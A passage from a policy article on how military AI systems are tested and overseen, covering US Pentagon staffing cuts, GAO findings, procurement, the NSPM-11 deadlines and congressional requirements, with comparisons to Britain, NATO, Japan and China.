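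Action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they were now assessing more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented operational shortfalls. Breaking Defense also reports gaps in expertise in electronic warfare, a particular concern for AI that has to recognise unfamiliar radar signals.

Other changes made the work harder. The office relies on a data store run by IDA, the research institute, so a stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. This is especially unhelpful with AI, because testers need old results to tell whether a retrained model has become worse. The office also lost secure workspace that its staff used for classified programmes.

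The action officers have seen the effects firsthand, but they also have an interest in keeping their jobs. Their warning is a prediction, and it will take years to find out whether it was right, because a fault that testers missed in 2025 may stay hidden until somebody uses the weapon in combat.

### The case for a smaller office

Hegseth wrote in his memorandum that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in DOT&E that slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. Cutting the nearly 100 posts would save only about $25 million of that, even if each post cost $250,000 a year, which is probably a high estimate. Most of the saving would have to come from contracts and other spending, such as outside analysts and data services.

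Some former officials think the services' own testers can compensate. This is reasonable, because those testers already run the trials, know the equipment and its crews, and can continue testing without someone in the Pentagon reading every plan. For a low-risk tool that sorts maintenance reports, a second layer of review may add nothing.

The argument is weaker for a weapon that the head of the service badly wants, because the testers belong to that service. Service testers are also less able to notice that the Army and the Air Force have bought models with the same weakness. Cutting DOT&E did not by itself give the services more testers. To support the argument, the department would have to show that the service test organisations have enough people who understand machine learning.

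The "middle tier of acquisition", a fast-track route for weapons, lets a programme skip many of the usual steps to produce a prototype or field a system within about five years. Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live fire tests. GAO asked whether Congress needs to explicitly require DOT&E to oversee these programmes. Such a requirement seems the most useful change under discussion, because a programme's choice of route is a poor indicator of how much harm its software could do.

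### The responsible-AI office

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. GAO found that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that quotes the GAO report, says a 2023 memo authorised the ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. CDAO officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

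The division's unfinished work is consistent with a shortage of staff. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The council in which the services and agencies discuss common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI.

Officials from four components told GAO that during this gap they ran into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting other components' methods while building its own oversight system. The council has since met again, but it still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it must meet.

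GAO also asked ten components about one AI project each. The projects included software for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives some of the answers:

- Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.
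- Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not.
- Four said that none of the project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI.

The three who didn't know about monitoring are the most worrying, because a programme needs to arrange monitoring before it signs a contract. But ten projects can't represent the whole department, as GAO warned. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with anything from about 7% to 65% of all projects. The survey also dates from the summer of 2025, so some answers may have changed.

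Two of the other replies describe problems that more staff in the central office would only partly solve. The Marine Corps said that the department's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much of the important work is done. The Air Force said that suppliers revealed too little about the data and algorithms in their proprietary models.

The department agreed to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing, but GAO reported no completion date. Earlier GAO recommendations on the AI workforce were still open in May 2026, so the agreement alone is weak evidence that anything will change soon. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI". If he is right, the vacancies should concern commanders who want working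 software as much as people who worry about ethics.

### Can buyers check what suppliers tell them?

Even a well-staffed test office depends on what the buyers wrote into the contract. In a 2026 study of how the Defense Department and three other agencies buy AI, GAO found that companies sometimes introduced AI products when the agency had no specific requirement for AI. Testers then have no agreed standard to test against, unless someone writes one afterwards. Some agencies buy AI as a continuing service instead of a product. This can simplify upkeep, but the supplier may then control the updates and most of the information about how well they work.

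ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting, reported that officials told GAO they had limited access to data scientists who could assess companies' proposals and the performance of their systems. Agencies were also not systematically sharing lessons from earlier purchases. A department that wants to deploy new models within 30 days of their release will struggle without such data scientists.

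In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that governments should treat buying as one of the main ways to keep their promises about responsible AI. They say a military must ask whether it needs AI for the job, keep an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims, and make clear who is responsible for each decision. The contract matters most because it sets out what the supplier has to prove and who is responsible for particular failures.

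They also recommend that governments publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documents and test procedures. A start-up could then design a product to meet the rules from the beginning. A published error rate for a target detector might help an enemy, so governments could publish the test procedures and the list of required documents but give the pass mark for a particular weapon only to cleared bidders.

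Goussac and Boulanin accept that some armed forces have good reasons to buy faster. They argue that buying in stages can even improve accountability, if somebody has to review the evidence at each stage. For the ship software, a navy might first pay for a small trial, then for one squadron, and then for the whole fleet. The supplier would have to meet a stated score each time. This works only if the navy is willing to stop after a bad result, which becomes harder once crews rely on the software.

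### What the June 2026 memorandum requires

Besides its general assurance duties, the White House memorandum NSPM-11 set deadlines for several documents and projects. The ones that matter most for assurance and maintenance are:

| Due in 2026 | Task | Officials named |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update the directive on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War |
| 3 September | Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; White House budget director |
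| 3 September | Plan access to advanced computing, including a test range if money is available | The president's science adviser; White House budget director |
| 3 October | Write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Director of National Intelligence; Secretary of War; National Security Agency (NSA) director |
| 3 October | Submit standard test methods, including methods for maintenance | Secretary of War, through the NSA director; Director of National Intelligence |
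| 3 October | Start exchanges of data and models between agencies | The same three officials and the Secretary of Energy |

Agencies must then revise their own rules to match and review them every year. They must also prioritize research on making AI reliable and controllable, if money is available.

One complaint about the memorandum is that it doesn't name an office to enforce its principles. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) found no dedicated oversight mechanism or reporting requirement for civil liberties, which leaves the responsibility with commanders and agency heads. It found the sections on assurance and buying better in this respect.

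The complaint partly applies to assurance. The memorandum names officials who must write the test methods, but nobody who must decide whether a particular system has passed. It mentions neither the CDAO nor DOT&E. It also defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting and repairing a loss of performance, but never uses the term again, so no official has to organise it.

Leaving this open is reasonable, because a mine detector and a language model need different experts, and a single approving office for every agency would probably become a bottleneck. In his half of the article by Nguyen and Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen sees an advantage in holding accountable the commanders and agency leaders who already have authority over the systems. Commanders can answer for a decision to use a tool, but they can't personally find out whether it fails in conditions such as fog. Nguyen also says that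 a standard depends on having the means to check it, and he wants Congress to pay for independent evaluation.

Horowitz finds more continuity than change in the memorandum and approves of its emphasis on human responsibility. But he doubts whether officials will follow it, and he thinks that many people will not trust this White House to put such a policy into practice. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, approved of what the memorandum says about testing. He said in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen". He thought 90 days was enough for modest changes to the weapons directive, but not for a thorough rewrite.

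The rewritten directive was still not public by early December, and progress on the other tasks is even harder for outsiders to judge. The test methods and the assurance strategy go to White House officials for review before publication, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex. An unpublished document may therefore be late, secret or still under review. The department could remove much of this doubt, without revealing any methods, by publishing a list of the tasks it has finished.

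### What Congress has added

The defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, does more to create a single process for assessing AI models. Section 1533 required the Defense Department to set up a team from several of its offices, under the CDAO, by June 2026. By June 2027 the team must produce a common framework for assessing models, including their performance, testing, security and documentation. The department must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028.

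A common framework would make it possible to compare a model the Navy uses with one the Army uses, and programmes wouldn't each have to invent their own rules. The timetable looks slow, though, when suppliers release major new models every few months. The act also gives more work to the CDAO, which already had too few responsible-AI staff. If the department doesn't hire people for the new work, the existing staff may produce a checklist that programmes fill in themselves.

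The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill on 8 December, so its AI rules, including any version of the incident-reporting scheme, placed no duties on the department.

### Britain

The British Ministry of Defence published its main rules on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. They are mandatory across the ministry and apply throughout a system's life, so they cover maintenance as well as the first decision to use it. Each main part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to see that people follow the rules.

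Britain also has a clearer tradition of making one person responsible for safety. After the Nimrod review, the armed forces introduced "duty holders", senior officers personally accountable for risks to life from the activities they command. If a duty holder thinks a drone's software is unsafe, they can stop the flights. This is simpler than the American system, which divides responsibility for risk among several officials. It helps less with errors that endanger nobody in peacetime, such as when a model can no longer identify an enemy frigate.

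There is less public evidence about how well the British rules work in practice. In the SIPRI study, whose cases include Britain, Goussac and Boulanin conclude that it "remains difficult to establish" how states carry out their commitments when they speed up buying. Britain is trying to buy faster, and its 2025 Strategic Defence Review set a three-month target for contracts to exploit commercial technology quickly. A senior officer with no test staff would struggle to check a supplier's claims in that time.

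Britain has no public equivalent of GAO's survey, which reported answers on monitoring and risk from each of ten AI projects. Publishing a similar survey would be cheap and would show whether the new officers have changed what programmes do.

### NATO

NATO has tried to create a shared standard for its members. In October 2022 its defence ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board and asked it to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. The board planned to finish the standard by the end of 2023. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 still described an alliance-wide system for testing AI as something members needed to build.

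A shared certificate would be useful if, for example, Denmark wanted to buy a model that Canada had already tested. The Danes could see how the Canadians had checked the data and whether the testers were independent. But the certificate would have to list the test conditions. A model that works with Canadian cameras in the Arctic may do worse with different cameras in the Baltic, so Denmark would still need to run some of its own tests.

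NATO also has little power to enforce such a standard. Its members own most of the alliance's weapons and may not want to show their test data even to allies. Certification may be most realistic for software that NATO buys for its own headquarters, because it can refuse to pay unless the supplier provides adequate evidence.

### Japan

Japan's Ministry of Defense published guidelines in June 2025 on using AI responsibly in the research and development of defence equipment. The guidelines sort projects by risk, and a project is high-risk if the AI's output could affect how a weapon uses destructive force, for instance by helping to choose a missile's target.

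High-risk projects go through two reviews. The first is a legal review of whether the equipment could comply with international and Japanese law and whether humans would remain suitably involved. The second is a technical review of matters such as reliability, safety, bias and whether operators can understand the system. The ministry will not develop a weapon that fails the legal review.

This order makes sense because there is no point in measuring the accuracy of a weapon that nobody may lawfully use. Sorting projects by risk also focuses most of the effort on the systems that could do the most harm. The weakness is that the guidelines concern research and development, while a system can get worse or be put to a new use years after it leaves the laboratory. Japan would need equally clear rules for retrained versions.

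### China

China publishes much less, so its formal rules are easier to describe than its practice. The People's Liberation Army introduced new regulations on equipment testing in February 2022. They divide the work into performance tests, operational tests and assessment of equipment already in service. On paper this resembles the American arrangement, and the in-service assessment could include checks for drift. But the regulations cover military equipment in general, and it isn't publicly known how testers apply them to machine learning or how often they reject a system.

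*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 study by Sam Bresnick for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed articles by Chinese defence experts in Chinese-language journals. Many of these experts worried about poor data, unreliable systems and inadequate testing. Their articles are better evidence than official statements, because they had little reason to exaggerate China's weaknesses to foreigners. But the articles are old by the standards of AI, and some of the experts may have been seeking money to solve the problems they described.

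The evidence of a problem with independence is stronger. Li Shangfu ran China's Equipment Development Department, which supervises weapons purchases, from 2017 to 2022. He later became defence minister but lost that post in 2023, and the Communist Party expelled him for bribery in 2024. The case suggests that suppliers could sometimes influence the officials who were supposed to judge their products, though it doesn't prove that anyone falsified the tests of an AI system.

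The American government evidently wants to know more too. NSPM-11 orders the intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI, including how other governments oversee it. Until more information becomes public, claims that China fields military AI faster because it tests less, or that its systems are less reliable for the same reason, are mostly guesses.
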